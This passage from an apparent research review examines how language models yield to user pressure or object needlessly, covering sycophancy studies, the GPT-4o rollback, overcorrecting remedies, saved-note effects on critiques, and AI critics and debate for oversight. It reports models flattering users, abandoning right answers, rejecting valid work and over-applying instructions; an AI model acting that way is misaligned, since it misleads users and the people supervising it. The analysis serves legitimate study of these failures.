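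Tests should count changes toward the correct answer separately from changes away from it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported sycophancy in 58% of cases, but that total includes the 43.5% of all cases in which the model changed toward the correct answer. A user with a valid point would want most of those changes. The distinction also matters to developers, because *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can make it less able to accept good corrections.

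In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured the effect of a rebuttal's form on how often models correct wrong answers and abandon right ones. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Where another model had answered differently, they presented its answer as the user's reply. In each case, exactly one of the two answers was correct.

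The table shows the average share of cases in which a model switched to the user's answer. The last two columns show how much each response should change the odds that the user is wrong, calculated from these shares.

| Form of the challenge | Switched when the user was right | Switched when the user was wrong | Ratio if the model stands firm | Ratio if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 1.6 | 0.68 |
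| Half of the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| The answer alone, in neutral terms | 31.7% | 16.4% | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| Both answers side by side, with no user | 55.7% | 31.1% | 1.6 | 0.56 |

All of these ratios are fairly weak. A user who thought they had a 50% chance of being wrong should raise that estimate only to 62% if they explain their reasoning in full and the model still disagrees. If the model gives in, they should lower it only to about 40%.

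A flat assertion changed the models' answers more often than a full argument did. Kim and Khashabi conclude that flat assertions change answers indiscriminately, since the gap between the first two columns is only 17 points, compared with 21 for full reasoning. But gaps shrink as both rates approach 100%, and discrimination measured by d′ is higher for the flat assertion (0.77) than for full reasoning (0.54). The flat assertion therefore seems mainly to have made the models more likely to switch, so a model that resists one gives stronger evidence that the user is wrong. The averages conceal large differences between models, however. GPT-4.1 switched in 82% of cases when the user was right and 47% when the user was wrong, while Llama 3.3 70B switched about 98% of the time in both.

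The quality of the rebuttal also mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both arguments on a 25-point scale in 319 cases with full reasoning. When the model changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher on average than the original argument. When it kept its answer, the original scored 2.6 points higher. These differences varied by about 7 points from case to case, so models often changed their answer when the rebuttal was worse or kept it when the rebuttal was better. The scores also came from a model, which may share the other models' bias toward arguments that sound good.

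Seven of the eight models switched answers less often when they compared the two answers side by side than when a user presented the same reasoning. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers in conversation and 13.4% in the comparison. A user who can't resolve a disagreement with a model can make the same comparison by pasting both arguments into a new conversation without saying whose they are.

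### Right answers, wrong answers and stubbornness

In every row of the table, models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. A medical study, *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found the reverse. The researchers asked ten models 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, then challenged each answer up to four times, with growing insistence, from mild confusion to open skepticism about the AI. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. The other models showed the same pattern to differing degrees, except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more likely to abandon its wrong answers than its right ones.

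GPT-5 kept 11.6% of its right answers and 31.6% of its wrong ones through all four challenges. If these rates held generally, a model's persistence would be evidence that its answer was wrong, multiplying the odds that it was right by 0.37. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, however, persistence was evidence that the model was right.

Kim and Khashabi's experiment gave users a built-in advantage when they were right, which the medical study largely lacked. Every wrong answer in Kim and Khashabi's experiment received a correct rebuttal, usually with reasons. In the medical study, a model wrote objections to whatever answer it saw, and nothing ensured that its objections to wrong answers were better than its objections to right ones.

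The studies also defined giving in differently. Kim and Khashabi counted only a switch to the user's answer, but the medical study counted any change at any of the four steps, so a model that went from a wrong "yes" to an equally wrong "maybe" counted as having abandoned a wrong answer. The "maybe" option may explain much of the result. Kim, Luo and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and then keep it. "Maybe" gives a skeptical user less to argue against, and it is wrong whenever the research supports a yes or a no. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", the models would have kept their wrong answers more often even without being especially confident in them.

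GPT-4.1 kept its wrong answers 5.1 times as often as its right ones, the largest ratio among the OpenAI models. But it kept only 2.5% of its right answers, which implies about 13% of its wrong ones, so it gave in nearly every time whether it was right or wrong. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the exception, is also hard to interpret because the Claude models had refused the standard prompt and got a different one that told them to rely on the evidence in the abstract.

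A third experiment, in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), helps separate the explanations. Six models answered each question twice, first from a neutral prompt and then from one that suggested an answer. The suggestion was always wrong and always different from the model's first answer. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models followed it more often when their first answer had been wrong. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the wrong suggestion on 25% of the questions it had got wrong and 8% of those it had got right. This suggests that models hold wrong answers less firmly than right ones, even when the user offers nothing better.

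Some of the selectivity in Kim and Khashabi's results may therefore come from this tendency to give up wrong answers more easily, and the rest from better arguments. Neither experiment shows that models stay selective under repeated pressure, and the medical study is a good reason to doubt that they do. That study also suggests that a model deserves no extra trust for keeping its answer after several protests that offer no argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?", without offering any argument, changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

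A single figure for how easily a model gives in is not much use either, because the rate can vary widely between tests. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) found that GPT-5 followed a false claim from a supposed authority 4% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 80% of the time. But GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its right answers in the medical study. When Kim, Luo and colleagues asked for an open-ended diagnosis instead of a yes, no or maybe, GPT-5 kept its position through all four challenges in 83% of cases.

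A tester can check whether a critic responds to the argument by varying only the argument. The tester collects some of the critic's mistaken objections and answers each one in two separate copies of the conversation, once with a sound rebuttal and once with an unsound rebuttal of the same length and tone. The tester also answers some correct objections with unsound rebuttals. Suppose the critic withdraws 16 of 20 mistaken objections after a sound rebuttal and 6 of the same 20 after an unsound one. The difference comes from the quality of the argument, because the objections are the same. If the critic also withdraws 4 of 20 correct objections after an unsound rebuttal, then an unsound rebuttal is at most slightly more likely to make it withdraw a mistaken objection than a correct one.

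### Comparing a revised belief with Bayes' rule

These tests require knowing who was right, which is often impossible for moral questions and forecasts. BASIL, a measure by Atwell and colleagues, compares a user's opinion with a third party's and also checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

Suppose the question is whether a negotiation will end in a deal, and the evidence is that the buyer has just raised the offer. In separate prompts, the tester asks the model for three probabilities. The model puts the chance of a deal at 40%, the chance of a raised offer if there will be a deal at 60%, and the chance of a raised offer if there won't be one at 30%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a deal after the raised offer:

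(0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 = 57%

The tester then asks the model directly for the chance of a deal given the raised offer. If it answers 70%, it has overreacted to the evidence by 13 points. If its answer rises to 85% when the user adds "I believe there will be a deal", the error grows to 28 points.

The user's opinion can also reduce the error by accident. If a model answered 45%, underreacting by 12 points, and the user's opinion pushed it to 55%, it would be only 2 points off. Atwell and colleagues found that a user's opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's typical error by about 10 points where the model had overreacted and become more agreeable, and reduced it by about 10 points where it had underreacted. The error barely changed over all cases, so an average can hide the effect of sycophancy.

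Attributing an opinion to the user instead of a third party multiplied the odds a model gave that opinion by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for a very small Llama model. That would raise a 50% probability to 52% for Haiku and 76% for the Llama model.

Consistency with Bayes' rule does not make a belief accurate, since a model can reason correctly from absurd estimates. The Bayesian calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that sensibly learned from a well-informed user would be marked wrong. The models were inconsistent even when nobody offered an opinion. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent of the six, and its stated probabilities still differed from the calculated ones by about 20 points. A gap between stated and calculated probabilities in a single conversation is therefore weak evidence of flattery, and a tester needs many questions to separate the user's effect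 from ordinary incoherence.

### The choice of grader

Researchers often use another model to judge whether a model gave in. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can change the verdict. The study recorded how often models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones after criticism. A model counted as "discerning" if it abandoned fewer than 25% of its right answers and corrected more answers than it spoiled, and as "sycophantic" if it failed both tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared discerning when GPT-4o was the judge, but deeply sycophantic when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

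Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had missed the sycophancy. That is plausible, but a harsher judge isn't always more accurate. GPT-5.5, for example, was too strict and rejected valid proofs. Changing the judge also doesn't always overturn a result. When Kim, Luo and colleagues regraded part of their medical study with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of o4-mini, every model appeared to give in less, but Google's models still resisted most and Anthropic's least. The ranking of models may therefore stay the same when a new grader changes the rates, but a likelihood ratio depends on those rates.

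Labels can mislead even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after criticism it abandons 90 of the right answers and corrects 60 of the wrong ones. It fails Chang and Geng's second criterion, if they count answers this way, because it spoiled more answers than it corrected. But it had far more right answers to lose, and it gave up only 10% of them while giving up 60% of its wrong ones, which is good selectivity.

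A fixed verdict, as in the hardware tests, avoids most of this problem, though it may hide a refusal or a hedge. When a model grades replies in ordinary prose, a person should check a sample that includes replies marked as keeping the original verdict, because some of them may have changed it without the grader noticing.

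## How training and instructions shift a model between flattery and needless objection

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

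A user may click thumbs-up as readily after praise for a flawed plan as after praise for a sound one, so the rating doesn't show whether the user was right. OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. They included no specific test for sycophancy, and although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, the company released the new version because users in a small trial liked it.

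In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to use training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Both remedies can overcorrect. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, a user says they asked ChatGPT 5.2 to stop saying "you're not crazy" and it replied that it would never speak about their mental state again. This is one person's account, and it is about an instruction applied too broadly, not about a disagreement over facts. Complaints about pushback are also weak evidence that a model objects too much, because a user who is wrong may find a correct objection as irritating as a needless one.

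### Better judgment or a lower threshold

A remedy for flattery can make a model better at telling when the user is wrong, or it can simply make the model object more. A small calculation shows how a reward can do the second without the first. Suppose a model earns 1 point for objecting to flawed work or approving sound work, plus a bonus b whenever it approves, because users like approval. If it puts the chance of a flaw at p, objecting earns p on average and approving earns 1 − p + b. Objecting pays only when

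p > (1 + b) ÷ 2

With no bonus for approving, the model should object when its estimate of p, the probability of a flaw, is above 50%. A bonus of 0.4 raises that threshold to 70%, and a penalty of 0.4 for approving, meant to correct flattery, lowers it to 30%. Neither changes the model's estimate of p, so it gets no better or worse at telling flawed work from sound work. Real training may also change how well the model estimates p, so its effects on the threshold and on that ability both have to be measured.

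The table compares two remedies for an invented model that rarely objects.

| | Objects when the user is wrong | Objects when the user is right | Ratio of an objection | Ratio of silence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| Lower threshold | 70% | 19% | 3.7 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 5% | 14 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Both remedies would get the same score on a benchmark in which the user is always wrong. But the lower threshold for objecting halves the weight of an objection as evidence that the user is wrong, while better discrimination between right and wrong claims nearly doubles it.

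### Fine-tuning a model to disagree

One remedy for flattery is to train a model further (fine-tune it) on invented conversations in which the correct response is to disagree with the user. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how models trained this way respond when the user is right. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added the correct answer as a tentative suggestion from the user. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B accepted 27.4% of these corrections, LLaMA 2 7B 35.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B 46.7%.

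The results for Qwen2.5 7B show how several remedies compare. Without any of these remedies, the model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly when the user made no suggestion.

| Remedy | Correct answers when the user suggests a wrong one | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | not reported |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree | 21.6% | 46.7% |
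| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned model resisted more wrong suggestions than the model that only reasoned step by step, but it also resisted more right ones, as we would expect if it had a lower threshold for objecting. Without an acceptance rate for the untreated model, we cannot tell how much fine-tuning reduced acceptance.

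Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, did best in both columns, which suggests better discrimination. The model explores many lines of reasoning, and training rewards each step that reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer, with a further reward if the final answer is correct. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is 2 bits when four answers are equally likely. If a step raises one answer to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each, entropy falls to 1.36 bits and the reward is 0.64, before some rescaling. This formula also rewards a step that makes the model more certain of a wrong answer, so only the reward for the final answer can discourage such steps.

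Some of the improvement was specific to the wording of the challenge. When Beigi and colleagues rephrased "I don't think that's right, are you sure" as "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", the accuracy of LLaMA 2 with SMART fell from 51.6% to 38.9%. All three models are small and old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current assistants behave, but they show that training against flattery can leave a model rejecting most valid corrections.

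### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

An instruction is cheaper than training. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tried one on six models with contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. After each question, they added a statement that the answer was yes or that it was no, with varying certainty. Their score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" when the user leans yes ÷ share of "yes" when the user leans no)

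A model that answers yes 60% of the time to users who lean yes and 30% of the time to users who lean no has a score of 0.30. A negative score means its answers shift away from the user's view, and zero means the user's view doesn't affect them.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users more. Haiku already tended to disagree. When users claimed to be certain, its average score was −0.35, which means it said yes less than half as often to people who were certain of yes as to people who were certain of no. Bhalla and Gligorić say in their discussion that Claude Opus 4.6 also overcorrected, but they report in their results that its score approached zero without reaching it.

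A contrarian model has not become independent of the user. Its answer still depends on what the user believes, only in the opposite direction.

Another prompt worked better. It gave the models ten worked examples and had them consider, before answering, what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. When users claimed certainty, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still followed such users (0.37), and Claude Haiku 4.5 still opposed them (−0.37). The comparison somewhat favors the longer prompt, because the short instruction required a one-word answer with no reasoning.

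Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the longer prompt had made the model ignore everything it was told. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, its answers still changed in response. They ran this check on only one model. Because none of the study's questions has an agreed answer, it also cannot show whether either prompt made a model better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

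### Approval seeking or overweighted evidence

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training on human preferences teaches models to seek the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the conversation, which is usually helpful. On this view, sycophancy about facts occurs when that process fails and the model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

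The explanations make different predictions. If a model agrees with a claim because agreement wins the user's approval, the claim should have less influence when someone else makes it or when the user cannot see the answer. Correcting sycophancy should also not prevent the model from learning from other sources.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a model's willingness to accept a wrong answer depends on who endorses it. They took multiple-choice questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) had answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence attributed it to a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert, than when the user stated it as a belief. The models followed the user somewhat more often than an unidentified third party. When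 the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer.

The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher stated accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). Some of this deference is reasonable, even though the source was always wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a 70% chance and the source's answer a 10% chance. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of its answer against the model's by 9a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the source's accuracy. The odds start at 1 to 7, or about 0.14, and rise to 0.32 if the source is 20% accurate, 1.3 if it is 50% accurate, and 12 if it is 90% accurate. The model should therefore keep its answer at 20% and switch at 50% or 90%.

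A user who writes "I believe the answer is C" supplies no such record, so nobody can calculate exactly how much weight the claim deserves. A user can also make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to a more credible source. When a user attributed an incorrect answer to a lookup tool, most models shifted nearly as much as they did after a real result from the tool.

To test for approval seeking more directly, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief affected the models' answers about equally in both cases. The models understood who would see the answer, since they answered questions about it and could use that information in a separate game where the best move depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

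This is good evidence that the models were not calculating how to please a user who was watching. It is weaker evidence against approval as the original cause. A model rewarded for agreement during training could have learned to give users' claims too much weight, and would keep doing so when nobody was watching. The prompts in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would count, so neither gave the model a reason to please anyone. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update could also be right, because it concerns what caused the behavior in training, while these experiments concern what happens when a trained model answers.

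### Less flattery, less learning

The overweighting account implies that a model that resists users may also resist better evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from a user and when it came from a credible source. In half of the questions, the suggestion corrected the model's wrong first answer, and in the other half it contradicted a correct one.

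| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic. But half of the credible source's suggestions were correct, and Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of those, even if it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 adopted at least 96% of the wrong suggestions from credible sources and at least 56% of the wrong ones from users, even if it accepted every correct one. These averages show that Sonnet 5 changes its answers much more readily, but not which model is better at deciding when to change them.

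Models could also differ because some were more confident in their first answers than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore varied the instructions within each model, using the two system messages against flattery described earlier. The messages mention only the user, but they also made the models less willing to follow credible sources. When a message reduced agreement with the user more, it also tended to reduce agreement with credible sources more, with a correlation of 0.87 across the four models.

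The pruning experiment looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated how removing each weight would affect those replies:

predicted change in loss = −weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

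The loss is higher when the model is less likely to produce a given reply. For a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.02, removing the weight is predicted to raise the loss by 0.01, so the sycophantic reply should become less likely. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary answers and removed the 1,000 others with the highest scores, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

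Pruning reduced sycophancy on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while leaving performance on reading, factual and coding tasks nearly unchanged. The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context. But they responded less to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake.

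Selecting weights using examples with credible sources and no user opinion picked out about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original selection with different examples picked out 70–85% of them, so the two behaviors seem to share only part of their mechanism. This result applies only to deference about facts. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that such deference shares a mechanism with excessive praise of a user's work or validation of a user's feelings, which were a large part of the problem with GPT-4o.

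### Too skeptical and too easily moved

Flattery and contrarianism are not always opposite ends of one scale. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether claims about cause and effect, 50 valid and 50 invalid, followed from the evidence described.

| Model | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims rejected | Ratio of an objection |
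|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 10% | 10 |

An objection from Claude 3.5 Haiku was weak evidence that a claim was invalid, but its approval was much more informative, with a ratio of 0.1.

In another part of the study, Chang asked about proposed interventions and then pressed each model to rethink its answer, right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned 75.8% of its right answers and changed only 5.4% of its wrong ones. The same model therefore rejected valid claims too readily and retreated too readily when a user objected. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its right answers and changed 64.9% of its wrong ones, so it was much better at correcting its mistakes while keeping its right answers.

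Chang suggests that safety training may reward refusal as a shortcut, but acknowledges that the behavior alone cannot show whether it came from that training or from the original training data. Most of the models in the study are also old. The study is better evidence that excess skepticism occurs than of what causes it.

### How training changes the use of base rates

A critic's threshold for objecting should depend on the base rate of flaws in the kind of work it reviews, meaning how common they are. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how six open models use base rates in a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. He compared the models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

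The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, because the odds before reading it rise from 1:4 to 4:1. Before post-training, the models reacted too little, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4. After post-training, five of the six reacted too much, multiplying the odds by at least 39, while the sixth hardly changed.

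These factors only roughly measure how much the models relied on the base rate, because post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general, and naming the human share first greatly reduced Gemma 3 4B's reaction. Still, a user who tells a critic that most of their drafts contain mistakes is giving it a base rate, and a post-trained model may raise its estimate of a flaw far more than that statement warrants.

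Post-training also reduced discrimination, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34 on the identical prompt, although the effect varied with the model, the text and the wording. In the clearest cases, d′ fell when the model learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. A model's judgment can therefore change without training that rewards approval.

Laubrock found the opposite effect on another task. Post-training fixed several models' poor judgment of whether statements containing "not" were true. In a further experiment, adding about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles to a model's training data improved its judgment of newspaper and textbook passages but made it rank chat messages in the wrong order. Training a critic on one kind of work could similarly make it worse at judging another.

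### Objections caused by a saved note

Many assistants save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a request for strict feedback is saved this way. In one case, a student told Claude Opus 4.7 that nobody had marked down the vague steps in their work until their grades collapsed. The model saved a note that included "Rigor over reassurance" and an instruction to flag leaps and unstated assumptions.

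In a new conversation, the user submitted an argument that a company could serve both existing and new customers because their preferences lay on a spectrum. Without a note, Opus 4.7 complained that the evidence was vague but praised the argument for rejecting a false choice between the two groups. None of its ten replies asserted a flaw in the reasoning, whereas all ten did when it was given notes from conversations like the student's. One of those called the rejection of a false choice a straw man, saying nobody had proposed such a choice.

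This is the clearest case of performative pushback in the literature covered here. The argument stayed the same, but the model went from praising a step to attacking it because of a note about something else.

The same thing happened with other arguments. Across 40 that two other models had judged sound, the notes raised the share in which Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw from about 1% to 60.5%. If it also objected to every flawed argument, an objection would be only about 1.7 times as likely for a flawed argument as for a sound one (1 ÷ 0.605). Without the notes, this likelihood ratio would be about 50 even if the model caught just half of the flawed arguments. Both judges may have missed weaknesses in some of the 40 arguments, but hardly in enough of them to explain the change. With such notes, Claude Fable 5 asserted flaws in 53.9% of the arguments, while GPT-5.6 was only slightly affected.

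The fault is easier to check in a mathematical example. Liang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a proof of the perfect-powers theorem discussed earlier. Human graders had given the proof full marks. To show that perfect powers become rare enough, the proof needs an upper limit on how many there are, and it includes one. Without notes, the model accepted the proof all ten times. With notes asking for rigor, it marked the proof down six times, once objecting that the proof lacked a lower limit. The argument doesn't depend on a lower limit, which is obvious anyway because every square is a perfect power.

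Notes in which people asked for kindness had the opposite effect. A user calculated the probability of drawing two face cards and wrote 12/221 instead of 11/221. Opus 4.7 missed the error in 2 of 10 replies without a note and in 9 of 10 with notes from people who had asked for comfort. In one of those nine replies, it calculated the correct fraction, 66/1326, then wrongly reduced it to 12/221.

The users had not asked for false feedback in either kind of request. The models had turned a remark about one situation into a general rule for judging the user's work, much as the forum user's request about one phrase became a ban on a whole subject. Someone who gets an unexpectedly harsh or generous review can check for this by turning off saved notes and custom instructions and submitting the same work in a new conversation. It is better to compare several reviews with and without those settings,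 because a single reply can differ by chance.

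## Using AI critics and debate to supervise other models

Developers also use one model's objections to supervise another. Training on feedback requires someone to say which answers are good. When a model writes code or proofs that its supervisors cannot fully check, it can be rewarded for work that only looks right. A critic model may help by pointing out possible faults for the supervisors to judge, because confirming a specific fault is often easier than finding it.

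Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They had people write summaries with a hidden flaw and asked others to look for faults. Reviewers who saw up to eight critiques written by a model found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. Because the model had to criticize every summary, even a perfect one, a critique could help only through its content.

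In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model to review code. It caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent around 50 minutes on each task. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, so allowing longer critiques was much like lowering the critic's threshold for objecting. People who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

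McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic objected, people who checked the objection found a substantial problem in 24% of the answers. Second reviewers who saw no critique found such problems in 6% of the "flawless" answers. If 6% is the right starting point, an objection multiplied the odds of a problem by about 5. That estimate is probably too high, because reading a critique can help a reviewer find a real problem but can also convince them of one that doesn't exist.

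### Critics that can agree and debaters that cannot

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more adversarial arrangement called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the true answer would tend to win.

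In later experiments, "debate" refers to two designs that give the judge different evidence. In one, the critic reads an answer and can agree or disagree with it. Its stance has a hit rate (how often it objects to wrong answers) and a false alarm rate (how often it objects to right ones), so it is evidence even for a judge who cannot follow the critic's reasoning. In the other, the developer assigns each debater a side. A debater assigned to attack an answer objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge can learn only from its arguments.

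*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes mixed early results with debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits, and weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which would not help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot evaluate it.

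### When a free critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied that harder case with a critic that could agree. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the answer and agreed or disagreed. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The instructions for the programming task told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a correct answer, so it had no reason to object to everything. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic present.

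Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect for the other two. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

The table converts their error counts into hit rates and false alarm rates, with the hit rate first. (The figures for the judge alone assume the same share of wrong answers as in the debates.)

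| Debater and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after the critic's opening | Gain from full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 36%, 6% | 73%, 5% | 70%, 5% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 64%, 17% | 78%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60%, 35% | 49%, 3% | 51%, 1% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 60%, 5% | 47%, 4% | 54%, 5% | 1.4 points |
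| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 68%, 21% | 63%, 16% | 68%, 17% | −0.2 points |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was true of the Opus critic even though it caught fewer wrong answers than its judge did alone, because it rejected almost no right answers and the judge had rejected about a third of them. The critic's d′ score was about 1.9 and the judge's was about 0.6. Reading the critic's output made this judge much less likely to reject right answers.

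The gpt-oss critic did not give its judge this advantage. Its objections had a likelihood ratio of about 10.5, so they would be strong evidence for someone with no opinion about the answer. But the judge's own objections were about as strong and more frequent. An objection can be good evidence alone and still add little for a judge who has already examined the work.

Equal ability doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement, since two equally good reviewers can help each other if they make different mistakes. The judge must also check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues had a model read the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The judges that benefited from debate had done some checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts after reading a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one.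 The smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person checked the model's classifications, but the drop for gpt-oss is probably too large to come from classification errors alone.

In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task was to produce a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the proposer's program would accept 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added an easy case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum, and the judge confirmed it, tested a new input, and rejected the program.

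On another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge could have checked this by reading three lines of code. Instead, it replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program has no such case, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

The study can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. A critic that is a copy of the proposer may also share its blind spots. In 85–100% of the reviewed cases where a critic approved a wrong answer, it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. A copy's approval is therefore less reassuring than an outside reviewer's might be.

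### One critique does most of the work

In the three pairs that gained, a judge that read only the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the whole debate, and their verdicts matched on 94–99% of questions. Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second proposer that defended its own answer, but only on code. This didn't reproduce the benefit of a critic, so that benefit doesn't seem to come simply from giving the judge more to read.

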